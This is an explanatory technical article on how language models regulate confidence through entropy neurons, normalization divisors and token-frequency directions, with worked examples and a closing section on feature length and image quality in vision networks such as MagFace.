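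For a perfect entropy neuron, this equals 1. Suppose that the first token in the table is correct, that the neuron supplies all of $n$, that $n$ is as long as $v$, and that the neuron's average activation is zero. Removing the neuron raises the correct token's probability from 0.77 to 0.87 and lowers the loss by 0.12 nats. If the divisor is frozen, removing the neuron changes neither the logits nor the loss.

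Stolfo and colleagues first ran the test on six entropy neurons and 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, using 25,600 tokens of web text. For the random neurons, freezing the divisor made no significant difference. For the entropy neurons, the total effect was substantially larger than the direct effect, which in some cases was only a small fraction of the total. Across the whole last layer, the neurons with the highest $\rho$ also depended most on the divisor.

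They then repeated the analysis in other models. The percentages are approximate and refer to the entropy neurons in each model.

| Model | Effect that passes through the divisor |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 80% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80% |
| Phi-2 | 80% |
| Pythia 410M and 1B | 30–40% |
| Gemma 2B | 30–40% |

In Pythia and Gemma, most of the change in loss remains when the divisor is held fixed. These models have neurons that write mainly into the null space, but those neurons do not act only through normalization. Stolfo and colleagues think that differences in architecture and training settings may be responsible, but they did not test which ones.

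This may be partly because adding a small vector perpendicular to the hidden state changes the divisor in proportion to the vector's squared length, but changes the numerator in proportion to its length. So if a neuron's contribution is short compared with the hidden state, even a modest part outside the null space can outweigh the effect of the divisor.

The percentages are also not strictly shares, because the two effects can oppose each other. If removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.3 nats directly and lowered it by 0.1 through the divisor, the total effect would be 0.2 and the formula would give −50%. A high value is good evidence that a neuron has little direct effect, which is what Stolfo and colleagues wanted to establish. They chose this formula because selecting neurons by the size of the divisor's effect alone would also include neurons with long output weights that strongly promote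 a particular token.

A more drastic test comes from the GPT-2 models in which Baroni and colleagues fixed every divisor. In GPT-2 Medium, the same three neurons stood out by norm and logit variance before and after the change, and their output weights still lay mostly in the null space. Replacing their activations with averages changed the loss in the original model but had no effect on it in the model with fixed divisors.

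Fine-tuning alone partly weakened the neurons, since the control model, which kept LayerNorm, showed a smaller effect than the original. The effect did not disappear in the control, so the fixed divisor must account for the rest of the reduction. With a fixed divisor, a vector in the null space cannot affect the logits.

### Why direct logit attribution misses the effect

Direct logit attribution is a common method for measuring how much each part of a network contributed to a prediction. It takes the vector that a neuron or attention head wrote, divides it by the divisor from the actual run, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. Because the method treats the divisor as a constant, the contributions of all the parts add up to the logits.

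This method assigns an entropy neuron a contribution close to zero because the unembedding matrix maps the neuron's vector almost to zero. In the example with a factor of 0.71, the attributed change is (0, 0, 0), but the neuron changes the logits by (−1.17, −0.59, 0). Each logit changes in proportion to its own value, so the effect depends on what the rest of the network has predicted, and no fixed list of promoted tokens can describe it. The logit lens also misses this effect, which is why Katz and Belinkov saw nearly uniform distributions.

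Other parts of a network change the divisor too. Baroni and colleagues compared direct logit attribution with the true effect of subtracting each attention head's output from the last hidden state and recomputing the divisor. (They call the true effect the direct effect, but Stolfo and colleagues use that term for an effect with the divisor held fixed.) For the correct token's logit in GPT-2 Small, direct logit attribution had an average error of 49% of the average size of the true effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. The error was zero in the version of the model with fixed divisors.

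## When entropy neurons act and what removing them changes

One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small is 11.2378, neuron 2378 in the last of the model's 12 layers, which are numbered from zero. Stolfo and colleagues ran the model on web text and clipped this neuron's activation, lowering any value above its average to that average.

Comparing the loss on each token showed that the neuron normally raises the loss slightly on tokens the model predicts correctly and prevents very large losses on some tokens where the model is confident and wrong. In one passage, GPT-2 confidently but wrongly continued "Mes" with "otherapy". The neuron was active there and reduced the resulting spike in the loss. The strongest entropy neuron in Llama 2 7B had the same effect.

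Stolfo and colleagues call this hedging. It can help because a confident mistake increases the loss much more than a little doubt does. Suppose only two tokens are possible and their logits differ by 5. An entropy neuron multiplies both logits by 0.7, reducing the gap to 3.5.

| | Gap of 5 | Gap of 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the top token | 0.993 | 0.971 |
| Loss if the top token is correct | 0.007 | 0.030 |
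| Loss if the other token is correct | 5.007 | 3.530 |

Hedging raises the loss by 0.023 nats when the model is right and lowers it by 1.477 nats when the model is wrong. It therefore reduces the average loss if the model is wrong in more than about 1.5% of such cases.

But the pattern of small costs and large savings doesn't show that the neuron detects mistakes. If a common factor $\beta$ multiplies all the logits and the correct token is $t$, the loss is $\log Z - \beta z_t$, and

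$$\frac{dL}{d\beta} = \mathbb{E}[z] - z_t.$$

When the correct token's logit $z_t$ is the highest, it is above the mean logit, so a smaller factor raises the loss. When $z_t$ is below the mean, a slightly smaller factor lowers the loss. Any neuron that shrinks the logits would produce this pattern, even if its activation were unrelated to the model's mistakes, so we need to know when the neuron is active.

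### Repeated text

Language models become very confident when a passage repeats. Much of this confidence comes from induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it. If a text has mentioned "Mr. Smith", they promote "Smith" after the next "Mr."

Stolfo and colleagues made 200-token sequences by duplicating 100 tokens of web text. They report using 100 such sequences in the main text and 500 in the appendix. In the second half of each sequence, GPT-2 Small's loss and entropy dropped sharply, and the activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. Entropy neurons changed more than almost any others in the last layer.

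They then clipped each neuron's activation in the second half to its average from the first half. For neuron 11.2378, this reduced output entropy by up to 70%, though the reduction in nats may be modest because copying had already made the entropy low. Clipping two of the other neurons slightly raised entropy, so entropy neurons don't all lower confidence in this setting.

The effect was weaker in ordinary text. In 1,000 web sequences that contained a repeated string of six tokens, clipping neuron 11.2378 reduced entropy by at most 20%. Neuron 11.2870 was strongly active only in the first few tokens of a repeat. Stolfo and colleagues point out that this is where it is least certain that the text will keep repeating, since a second "Mr." may be followed by a different name.

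These experiments show that the neurons respond to repetition, but they are a poor test of whether the response is useful. The copied token in a duplicated sequence is always correct, so lowering the model's confidence in it raises the loss. Lower confidence would help when a repeat ends early, but the duplicated sequences contain no such cases.

### From induction heads to entropy neurons

When an induction head has nothing to copy, it usually attends to the first token. Stolfo and colleagues used this to switch heads off, by forcing them to attend only to the first token. Switching off the strongest induction head, which is in layer 5, cut the average activation of neuron 11.2378 from about 9 to about 4. Switching off two other induction heads on their own made little difference, but switching off all three brought the neuron's activation close to its level in the first half of the sequence.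 Switching off other heads in the same layers had little effect.

The neuron might respond to the particular token that the heads promote, or to a general signal that copying is under way. To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced the strongest head's output with its average over the second half of the sequences. This removes most of the information about which token to copy. The neuron's activation fell only from about 9 to about 8, so it seems to respond mainly to the general signal.

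The induction heads' signal isn't enough by itself to activate the neurons, because supplying the same average output in the first half hardly activated them. The signal also seems to reach the neurons indirectly. The induction heads had no especially strong direct effect on five of the six neurons, and later attention and feed-forward blocks probably pass the signal on.

The neuron's activation therefore depends on a situation in which the model tends to be very confident, which is different from detecting overconfidence.

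### Answers taken from a document

Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *INTRYGUE*, found the same connection in retrieval-augmented generation, where a model answers from documents it is given. On answers where the five strongest induction heads had been most active, they replaced the outputs of those heads with their averages. The activity of the entropy neurons typically fell in all three models tested, while doing the same to five random heads had almost no effect. In a separate test, replacing the activations of 30 entropy neurons with their averages lowered the entropy of the output, while doing this to 50 random neurons from the same layer changed it very little.

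Developers often use high entropy as a warning that a model may be making something up, but an answer copied correctly from a document can activate the entropy neurons and so look less certain than it otherwise would. The neurons cancel only part of the confidence that copying adds. Removing the induction heads raised entropy overall and made the correct answers less probable.

To compensate, Kuleshova and colleagues multiply the entropy by a measure of how inactive the induction heads are. For long answers by Llama 2 7B to web search questions, this raised the AUC for detecting hallucinations from 0.65 to 0.72. The gain was smaller for short conversational answers. The improvement is only indirect evidence that entropy neurons were causing the problem. Induction head activity itself helps predict whether the document supports an answer, so including it could improve the score even if entropy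 neurons did nothing. A more direct test would be to remove the neurons and see whether entropy then detects hallucinations better.

### Do entropy neurons suppress copying?

Tighidet and colleagues argue instead that entropy neurons restrain copying from the context and so help a model keep to what it learned in training. Their prompts state something false and then repeat the statement without its ending, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model can answer from the context ("Italy"), from what it has learned ("France"), or with something else.

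One study replaced the activations of the entropy neurons with their averages and did the same for 100 random sets of neurons as a comparison. The largest shift was among prompts to which the model had originally given neither expected answer. Phi-1.5 switched to the answer in the context on 2.5% of these prompts, compared with 0.3% for the random sets. The entropy-neuron figure was 6.2% in Llama 3 8B, 3.3% in GPT-2 and 2% in Pythia 1.4B.

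Learned answers were much more stable. Removing Phi-1.5's entropy neurons changed only 0.4% of its learned answers to the one in the context, compared with 0.2% for random sets of neurons. In one of these cases, the prompt claimed that Google had released Mac OS X Panther, and the model switched from "Apple" to "Google". In GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Llama 3 8B, removing the entropy neurons changed the source of the answer more often than removing about 99% of the random sets did. The evidence was weaker in Mistral 7B and Pythia 1.4B, where the figures were 91% and 92.5%.

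Shrinking all the logits together can't explain the changed answers, because Tighidet and colleagues always took the most probable token, and multiplying every logit by the same factor doesn't change which token that is. The neurons must have acted through the fixed part of the logits that LayerNorm's bias adds or through the part of their output weights outside the null space. Llama 3 8B had the largest shift and uses RMSNorm, which has no bias, so its shift probably came from the direct effect of the weights. The neurons may suppress copying a little, but this is probably separate from the effect on entropy that they are named for.

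### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

When Baroni and colleagues fixed every divisor in GPT-2 models, the top three entropy neurons no longer had any effect. These models were also overconfident, which seems to support the idea that the neurons limit confidence.

In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53. The expected calibration error, which measures the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.019 to 0.034. (Baroni and colleagues print the first figure as 0.0019, but their confidence interval for it runs from 0.018 to 0.020, so this must be a misprint.)

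Losing the entropy neurons explains only part of the change. Ablating all three in the original GPT-2 Medium lowered entropy by a little over 3%, while removing LayerNorm lowered it by about 12%. In GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned a control model with LayerNorm in place, then ablated its top three entropy neurons. Its entropy then matched that of the model without LayerNorm, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06. The researchers conclude that the overconfidence must have other causes too.

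One possible cause is that normalization limits confidence by itself. It fixes the length of the final hidden state, apart from the learned gain and bias, so the gap between two logits cannot grow without limit. Replacing normalization with a fixed divisor removes this limit. Three of 10,000 test sequences contained characters, such as tabs and form feeds, that were missing from the fine-tuning data for the version of GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm. Its loss on single tokens in these sequences rose into the millions, which pushed its average loss on the whole dataset to 130, though the median was 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01.

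Fine-tuning also affects confidence. Results for GPT-2 XL on text without such characters include the control model:

| GPT-2 XL | Entropy | Calibration error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.396 | 0.022 | 2.542 |
| Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | 2.358 | 0.022 | 2.540 |
| Fine-tuned without LayerNorm | 2.381 | 0.025 | 2.568 |

The control is the most confident of the three models, but its calibration is no worse than the original's. A model can become more confident by getting better at the task, so lower entropy does not necessarily mean overconfidence. The model without LayerNorm is slightly less confident than the control and slightly worse calibrated.

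Baroni and colleagues also report that the top three neurons behaved differently in the original GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, where ablating them "caused confidence to increase rather than decrease". But ablation also increased confidence in GPT-2 Medium, so they may have meant that it decreased confidence in XL. If so, the top three neurons make XL more confident on balance.

### Base models and post-trained models

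Post-trained models tend to be more overconfident than their base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* found nearly the same entropy neurons in both versions of each model, and concluded that these neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence, which concerns only weights. A neuron's effect also depends on its activation, and post-training could change the hidden states that activate it without changing the neuron itself. Post-training may also leave most neurons' weights nearly unchanged, in which case the overlap would not be specific to entropy neurons. The method considered only the quarter of last-layer neurons with the longest output weight vectors. It may have missed some entropy neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, because those that Tighidet and colleagues found in the closely related Llama 3 8B have unusually short output weight vectors.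 The comparison does show that post-training did not substantially change the weights of the neurons it examined. Measuring these neurons' activations on the same text in both versions, then ablating them, would show whether they act differently in the two versions.

### Is "calibration" the right word?

A model is well calibrated if the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Lowering confidence improves calibration only where the model would otherwise be overconfident. Stolfo and colleagues describe entropy neurons as helping to calibrate the model, but acknowledge that they have no precise definition of confidence and use entropy as a rough proxy.

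Their main measure of a neuron's importance, the total effect, averages the absolute change in loss, so it can't show whether the neuron improves or worsens predictions. Baroni and colleagues found that ablating any of the top three neurons in the original GPT-2 Medium raised its loss, which means the neurons help on average. The benefit is small, because ablating all three together changed the loss by only 0.1%.

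The ablation methods could also hide part of what the neurons do. Replacing an activation with its average removes only the variation around that average, so it would change nothing for a neuron that had the same activation on every token, even if that neuron were keeping the model from being overconfident. Katz and Belinkov's original suggestion, that these neurons add a roughly constant bias, therefore remains largely untested. Clipping has a different limitation because it only lowers activations. For a neuron that raises entropy, it removes the cases where the neuron makes the model less confident than usual and leaves the cases where it makes the model more confident.

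"Hedging" is a safer description of 11.2378, because it doesn't imply that the resulting confidence is correct. To justify "calibration", researchers would need to measure calibration error with and without the neurons, separately for repeats that continue and repeats that break off. They would also need to test larger models, since these experiments only used models with up to 13 billion parameters.

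## Word frequency and uncertainty stored as directions

Entropy neurons lower confidence by shrinking the logits. A model can also lower it by moving its prediction toward the unigram distribution, which is a sensible guess when the context gives little information about the next token. In Pythia 410M, Stolfo and colleagues found that outputs with higher entropy tended to be closer to the unigram distribution of the Pile, the model's training corpus. They then looked for neurons that control this distance.

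They started from the centred log-frequency vector, which has one component per token:

$$v_i = \log p_i - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{V}|}\sum_j \log p_j,$$

where $p_i$ is the token's share of the corpus and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. For the unigram distribution (0.67, 0.24, 0.09), $v$ is (1, 0, −1). Adding $v$ to equal logits gives the unigram distribution, and adding more of it favours common tokens even more strongly.

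To see how much of a neuron's effect runs along $v$, they replaced its activation with its average, which changes the logits from $l$ to $l'$. They then restored the original component along $v$:

$$\tilde l = l' + \frac{l \cdot v - l' \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\,v.$$

Suppose the ablation changes the logits from (4, 2, 0) to (3, 2.2, 0.8). The correction gives (3.9, 2.2, −0.1), which is nearly the original, so almost all of this neuron's effect was along $v$.

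Some last-layer neurons in Pythia 410M depended substantially on this direction, and Stolfo and colleagues named them token frequency neurons. For five they examined closely, the neurons' effect on the loss shrank when they held the component along $v$ fixed. Ablating token frequency neurons changed the output's divergence from the unigram distribution about as much as ablating some of the entropy neurons did. GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B also have token frequency neurons.

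The correction alone can't distinguish entropy neurons from neurons that write along the frequency direction, because multiplying all the logits by one factor also changes their component along $v$. In the three-token example, (4, 2, 0) is $2v$ plus a constant, so the correction would undo an entropy neuron's whole effect. Real logits have many other components, so the correction would undo only part of that effect. Freezing the divisor of the final normalization distinguishes the two kinds better, because it removes the effect of an entropy neuron but not that of the other kind.

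### Less confident, but with fewer common words

When active, neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M moves the output toward the unigram distribution, raises entropy, and raises the loss on tokens that the model predicts correctly. Its output weights have a negative component along $v$, so it suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, whereas we would expect a neuron that moves the output toward the unigram distribution to promote common tokens.

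Stolfo and colleagues conclude that, on average, the model gives common tokens more probability than their frequency warrants. The three-token example shows why such a bias would reverse the sign. The last column gives the KL divergence from the unigram distribution to the output.

| Logits | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2v$ | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
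| $v$ | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.27 |

Subtracting $v$ raises entropy at both steps, but brings the output closer to the unigram distribution only at the first step. So the effect of a token frequency neuron depends on the output distribution before the neuron acts, and you can't tell from its weights alone whether it moves the output toward or away from the unigram distribution.

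### The frequency direction in token vectors

A softmax model almost has to store frequency along a direction. Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, derive this from the formula for the output. If $w_i$ is a token's output row and $y$ the normalized hidden state, then $\log p_i = w_i \cdot y - \log Z$. Averaging over many contexts gives

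$$\overline{\log p_i} = w_i \cdot \bar y - \overline{\log Z}.$$

The last term is the same for every token, so a token's average log probability depends only on how far its row extends along the mean hidden state $\bar y$. This result is exact, but Cho and colleagues then replace the average of the logarithm with the logarithm of the average, an approximation that is accurate if the token's probability doesn't vary too much between contexts.

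They tested the result by predicting the log of each token's average probability from the components of its output row. The adjusted $R^2$ was 0.89 in GPT-2 and GPT-2 XL, 0.86 in Pythia 2.8B and 0.88 in GPT-J, and about zero with random targets. Given the derivation, the good fit mostly confirms that the approximation is harmless. It is more surprising that the input rows also predicted the output probabilities in the two untied models, with an $R^2$ of 0.81 in Pythia and 0.66 in GPT-J, because the input rows don't appear in the formula.

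A row's position along $\bar y$ also affects its length, so this direction could account for some of the relation between frequency and row length.

Cho and colleagues edited the output rows of ten random tokens, aiming to raise or lower each token's average probability by a factor of up to 20. The resulting probabilities missed their targets by a factor of about 1.2 on average in GPT-2 and 1.9 in GPT-2 XL. This shows that a row's position along the direction controls how often the model predicts that token, but not that the model moves its hidden states along the direction from one context to the next.

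In GPT-2 Small, steering the final hidden state by adding a frequency direction changes the top token only if the added vector is very long. That length is large or small only relative to the length of the state and the length needed along the direction to reproduce the unigram distribution, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the model hardly uses the direction.

Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, supply that scale. They use least squares to find the vector $d$ for which $Wd$, with $W$ the unembedding matrix, comes closest to the log frequencies of tokens in the Pile. The fit has an $R^2$ of 0.75 in Pythia 410M and 0.92 in the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters. They then split each normalized state into a part along $d$ and a perpendicular remainder:

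$$y = \lambda d + y_{\text{context}}, \qquad p_i \propto p_{\text{unigram},i}^{\,\lambda}\; e^{w_i \cdot y_{\text{context}}}.$$

The unigram distribution contributes fully to the prediction at $\lambda = 1$ and not at all at $\lambda = 0$. The final normalization has already removed the state's original length, so $\lambda$ reflects the state's direction.

On Wikipedia passages, $\lambda$ fell as coherent text accumulated. It stayed high when Liu and colleagues shuffled the tokens, and rose sharply again where they spliced two articles together. After about 250 tokens, $\lambda$ averaged 0.86 in Llama 3.2 1B, 0.44 in Llama 3.2 3B and 0.17 in Llama 3.1 8B. How far the state turns toward a fixed direction thus reflects uncertainty.

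They also intervened on 200 final states in Llama 3.2 3B. Raising $\lambda$ from −0.5 to 1.5 steadily moved the output toward the unigram distribution, while equally large changes in random directions left its distance from that distribution about the same. So in this model, a shift of ordinary size along the direction clearly affects the output. The benefit for users is less certain. Multiplying $\lambda$ by 0.65 raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on mathematical word problems from 87.7% to 89.4%, but Liu and colleagues picked the best factor afterwards, and only two of nine models improved significantly.

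$\lambda$ can miss some of the model's reliance on word frequency, because the remainder of the state can favour common tokens too. Suppose a common, a middling and a rare token have the output rows (1, 1), (0, 1) and (−1, −2), and $v$ is again (1, 0, −1). Then $d = (1, 0)$ reproduces $v$ exactly. The state (0, 1) has $\lambda = 0$, but its logits are (1, 1, −2), which make the common token about 20 times as likely as the rare one. This is possible because perpendicular parts of the state can produce logits that aren't perpendicular. So although $\lambda$ drops slightly below zero in long contexts in Llama 3.1 70B, this doesn't prove that the model suppresses common tokens overall. Values below 1 also don't contradict the explanation for neuron 23.417, since Stolfo and colleagues measured the component along $v$ in the logits.

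### A few dimensions that favour common tokens

The direction $d$ can spread over many components of the hidden state. In the Llama and Pythia models, the ten largest components account for only 15% to 34% of the squared length of $d$, but a few components can still have a large effect.

In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025), Macocco, Graichen and colleagues looked for dimensions of the last layer that have extreme values on most inputs. They ran 50,000 passages through eight models and called a dimension an outlier if its median size was in the top 1% of all activations in the layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 such dimensions out of several thousand. The table shows the effect of setting these dimensions to zero in six of the models.

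| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, before and after | Distinct tokens predicted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0%, 34.3% | 7,504, 11,116 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1%, 41.0% | 8,317, 13,320 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2%, 41.8% | 8,034, 12,030 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 48.4%, 48.0% | 8,229, 8,539 |
| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7%, 42.5% | 7,911, 9,026 |
| Stable LM 2 12B | 23 | 49.4%, 30.2% | 8,029, 1,821 |

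Zeroing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the outliers, Pythia 12B predicted 195 different tokens, most often "the", and was still right 4.7% of the time. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B followed the same pattern as the first three models, but the other three did not. In Gemma and OPT, the outliers' contributions to the logits roughly cancel out, and Stable LM predicted fewer different tokens without its outliers rather than more.

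The outlier dimensions act almost like a constant. When Pythia 12B predicts "States", correctly or not, they still add about 5 to the logit of "the", which the other dimensions have to outweigh. The preference for common tokens begins before most of the outlier dimensions appear. After 500 training steps, Pythia 12B had only one outlier dimension but already predicted "the", "and" and "of" too often. Dozens of outliers appeared by step 4,000, and removing them did substantial damage only later.

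These values are so large that they also make the state longer. But the state favours "the" because particular components of it match those of the token's row. An equally long vector along other axes would favour different tokens.

### A bias that the division doesn't shrink

In Pythia 12B, many of the outlier dimensions have large values in the final LayerNorm's bias. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) had already linked this bias to word frequency in BERT and GPT-2. Across the vocabulary of GPT-2 Small, the dot product of the bias with a token's row of the output matrix had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the token's frequency.

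Removing the bias increased the KL divergence between the model's average prediction and the corpus frequencies. The divergence rose from 0.14 to 0.83 in GPT-2 Small and from 0.14 to 0.34 in GPT-2 Medium, but only to 0.17 in the two larger models. Larger GPT-2 models must therefore store most of their frequency information elsewhere.

An entropy neuron leaves the bias's part of the logits, $c$, unchanged and multiplies the rest, $u$, by a factor $\beta$:

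$$z = \beta u + c.$$

If $c$ follows log frequency, the output at $\beta = 0$ is close to the unigram distribution and not to a uniform one. Entropy no longer has to rise along the way, either. Differentiating it as before gives

$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = -\text{Cov}(z, u) = -\beta\,\text{Var}(u) - \text{Cov}(c, u),$$

with both taken under the current probabilities. If the context favours rare tokens, $u$ and $c$ pull in opposite directions, and the covariance between them can be negative enough to reverse the sign. For example, let $c$ be (1, 0, −1), and let the context favour the rare token with $u = (-4, 0, 4)$.

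| $\beta$ | Logits | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−3, 0, 3) | 0.00, 0.05, 0.95 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | (−1, 0, 1) | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 0.25 | (0, 0, 0) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 |
| 0 | (1, 0, −1) | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.83 |

As the scaled part shrinks, the model first becomes less confident in the rare token, then more confident in the common one. An entropy neuron probably never shrinks the logits enough to reach the second stage on ordinary text. But even a small reduction gives the fixed part more weight, so in a model with a strong frequency bias, such as GPT-2 Small, an entropy neuron also partly acts like a token frequency neuron by shifting predictions toward common tokens. In Llama models, which have no such bias, any constant preference for common tokens shrinks with the rest of the logits.

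### Uncertainty without length

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) measure a model's uncertainty from the direction of its hidden states, ignoring their length. They start from words that express doubt, such as "ambiguous" and "inconclusive", and words that express certainty, such as "doubtless". They translate each word's output row into a direction at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network, using that layer's average effect on the last layer. They then subtract the certainty directions from the uncertainty directions to get four axes, for ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty.

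To score an answer, they take the hidden state at the marker that ends the model's reasoning, scale it to length 1 and project it onto the four axes. They also scale the resulting vector of four numbers to length 1, so the score depends only on the numbers' proportions and signs. The score is higher when the state points toward one or more kinds of uncertainty.

Braun and colleagues tested whether wrong answers get higher scores than right ones, comparing only answers with similar numbers of tokens. The table gives the AUC for this score, for the average entropy of the model's predictions, and for the product of the two.

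| Model | Direction score | Entropy | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.663 | 0.661 | 0.684 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.667 | 0.689 | 0.710 |
| Magistral 1.1 | 0.676 | 0.626 | 0.683 |

The direction score does about as well as entropy and adds some information to it, so uncertainty can be read from a hidden state without using its length. Braun and colleagues didn't test a score based on length alone, so their results don't show whether length contains the same information.

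They also steered the models by adding a multiple of one axis to the hidden states, scaled to each state's length. In their examples, this made the models hesitate even over simple questions. Adding a perpendicular vector one tenth as long as the state turns the state by 5.7° but lengthens it by only 0.5%, so the change in direction is more likely to have caused the hesitation than the change in length.

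### An experiment that separates the two

Vardhan and Teja compared changes in length with equally large changes in direction, which they made by random rotation. A random rotation disturbs everything that the direction encodes, so the resulting damage can't show where a model stores frequency or uncertainty. The two changes also grew unequally. Both started at a displacement of 5, but by the last layer of Pythia 410M the rotated states had moved by 124 on average and the rescaled ones by 39.

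Exchanging the lengths of real hidden states would be a more specific test. Take a context $A$ in which the model is confident and a context $B$ in which it is uncertain, and replace the hidden state of $A$ at some middle layer with

$$h' = \|h_B\|\,\frac{h_A}{\|h_A\|}.$$

If the model stores uncertainty in the length, the entropy of its output should move toward that of $B$. If it stores uncertainty in the direction, the entropy should stay near that of $A$, and should move toward that of $B$ only when $A$ is given the direction of $B$ and keeps its own length. Swapping lengths between equally confident contexts would show how much a change of length alone disturbs the model. The same design works for word frequency, with the output's divergence from the unigram distribution measured instead of its entropy.

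Repeating the experiment twice, with a different route blocked each time, would show how any effect reaches the output. Freezing the divisor of the final normalization blocks the route that entropy neurons use, and holding the logits fixed along $v$ blocks the route that token frequency neurons use. The swap has to happen before the last layer's output, because the final normalization would erase a change made there to the length of the whole state.

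## Feature length as confidence and image quality in vision networks

An image classifier turns an image into a feature vector $f$, then takes the dot product of $f$ with each class's weight vector to get the logits. Convolutional classifiers such as ResNet don't normalize $f$ before the dot product, so a longer $f$ in the same direction makes the prediction more confident.

### How cross-entropy affects length

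Let $r$ be the length of the feature and $s_i = w_i \cdot \hat f$ the logit that class $i$ gets per unit of length, so that $z_i = r s_i$. If the true class is $t$, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss has the same form as for the common factor $\beta$ that entropy neurons change:

$$\frac{dL}{dr} = \sum_i p_i s_i - s_t.$$

Lengthening the feature lowers the loss if the true class's logit is above the average of the logits weighted by their predicted probabilities, and raises the loss if that logit is below the average. The second derivative of the loss with respect to length is the variance of the $s_i$, which is never negative, so the loss can't have several separate minima.

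For example, suppose a feature's direction gives three classes the scores 1, 0.8 and 0. The table shows the loss at several lengths, depending on which class is correct.

| Length | Loss if class 1 is correct | Loss if class 2 is correct | Loss if class 3 is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 2.59 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 1.18 | 4.38 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 1.78 | 8.18 |

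If the top class is correct, a longer feature always lowers the loss, but by less with each further unit of length. The loss is lowest at a length of about 1.4 if class 2 is correct, and at zero if class 3 is correct.

Many training images can have nearly the same feature direction but different labels. If a share $q_i$ of them belongs to class $i$, the average derivative is $\sum_i (p_i - q_i)\,s_i$. With two classes and scores of 1 and −1, the best length makes the predicted probability match the share of correct labels. That length is 2.3 if the direction points to the right class 99% of the time, 1.1 if it is right 90% of the time, and zero if it is right 50% of the time. Length therefore acts like an inverse temperature chosen separately for each image, and we expect easy images to have long features and ambiguous ones to have short features.

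A real network can't adjust each feature's length separately, because the same weights produce the features of all images. *MagFace* (Meng, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) plotted 512 training faces from a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy and found that the loss was almost independent of feature length. This could be because the network already classified nearly all of these faces correctly. The derivative would then be close to zero, and differences in length would hardly affect the loss. Still, the result shows that the derivation describes a pressure during training and doesn't guarantee a correlation afterwards.

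The derivation also doesn't determine feature length for unfamiliar images. A network trained only on cats and dogs has no training loss for a picture of a truck, so training doesn't directly set the length of the truck's feature. The feature may be short because the truck lacks the details the network learned to detect, or long because it contains many of them.

### MagFace: a margin that grows with length

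A face recognition system has to compare photos of people who were not in its training data, and it usually does so by the cosine similarity of the photos' features. In training, each person is a class. The usual losses scale both the feature and the class vectors to length 1 and multiply their cosine by a constant $s$, typically 64, so the loss does not depend on the feature's length.

ArcFace, a widely used loss of this type, also adds a margin $m$ to the angle $\theta$ between a face's feature and the correct person's vector, so the correct logit becomes $s\cos(\theta + m)$. With a margin of 0.5 radians (about 29°), a feature 40° from the correct vector gets a logit of 23, the value for 69°, instead of 49. To get the same loss as before, the network has to move the feature closer to the correct vector.

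*Local and Global Feature Attention Fusion Network for Face Recognition* credits Rajeev Ranjan and colleagues as the first to relate the length of face features to image quality.

 Meng and colleagues built that relation into the loss. If $a$ is the length of a face's feature before scaling, the MagFace loss is

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\theta + m(a))}}{e^{s\cos(\theta + m(a))} + \sum_{j} e^{s\cos\theta_j}} + \lambda\, g(a),$$

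where the sum runs over all the other people. The margin $m(a)$ rises in a straight line with length, so a longer feature makes the classification task harder. The extra term $g(a) = 1/a + a/110^2$ falls as length rises to 110, its upper limit, so it rewards long features.

The best length is where the two effects balance. Let $q$ be the probability that the softmax gives to all the wrong people together. Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives

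$$q\,s\,m'(a)\sin(\theta + m(a)) = -\lambda\,g'(a).$$

In the best-performing settings from an experiment with a smaller network, the margin rises from 0.4 at length 10 to 0.8 at length 110, and $\lambda$ is 35. With these settings, the best length falls from about 47 when $q\sin(\theta+m)$ is 0.05 to 35 at 0.1, 25 at 0.2 and 12 at 1.

A blurred face lacks the details that distinguish one person from another. Its feature therefore tends to lie far from the correct person's vector, and the network assigns more probability to the wrong people than to the correct one. Shortening the feature reduces that margin and therefore the loss. After training on many such examples, the network produces short features for blurred faces, including those of people it was not trained on.

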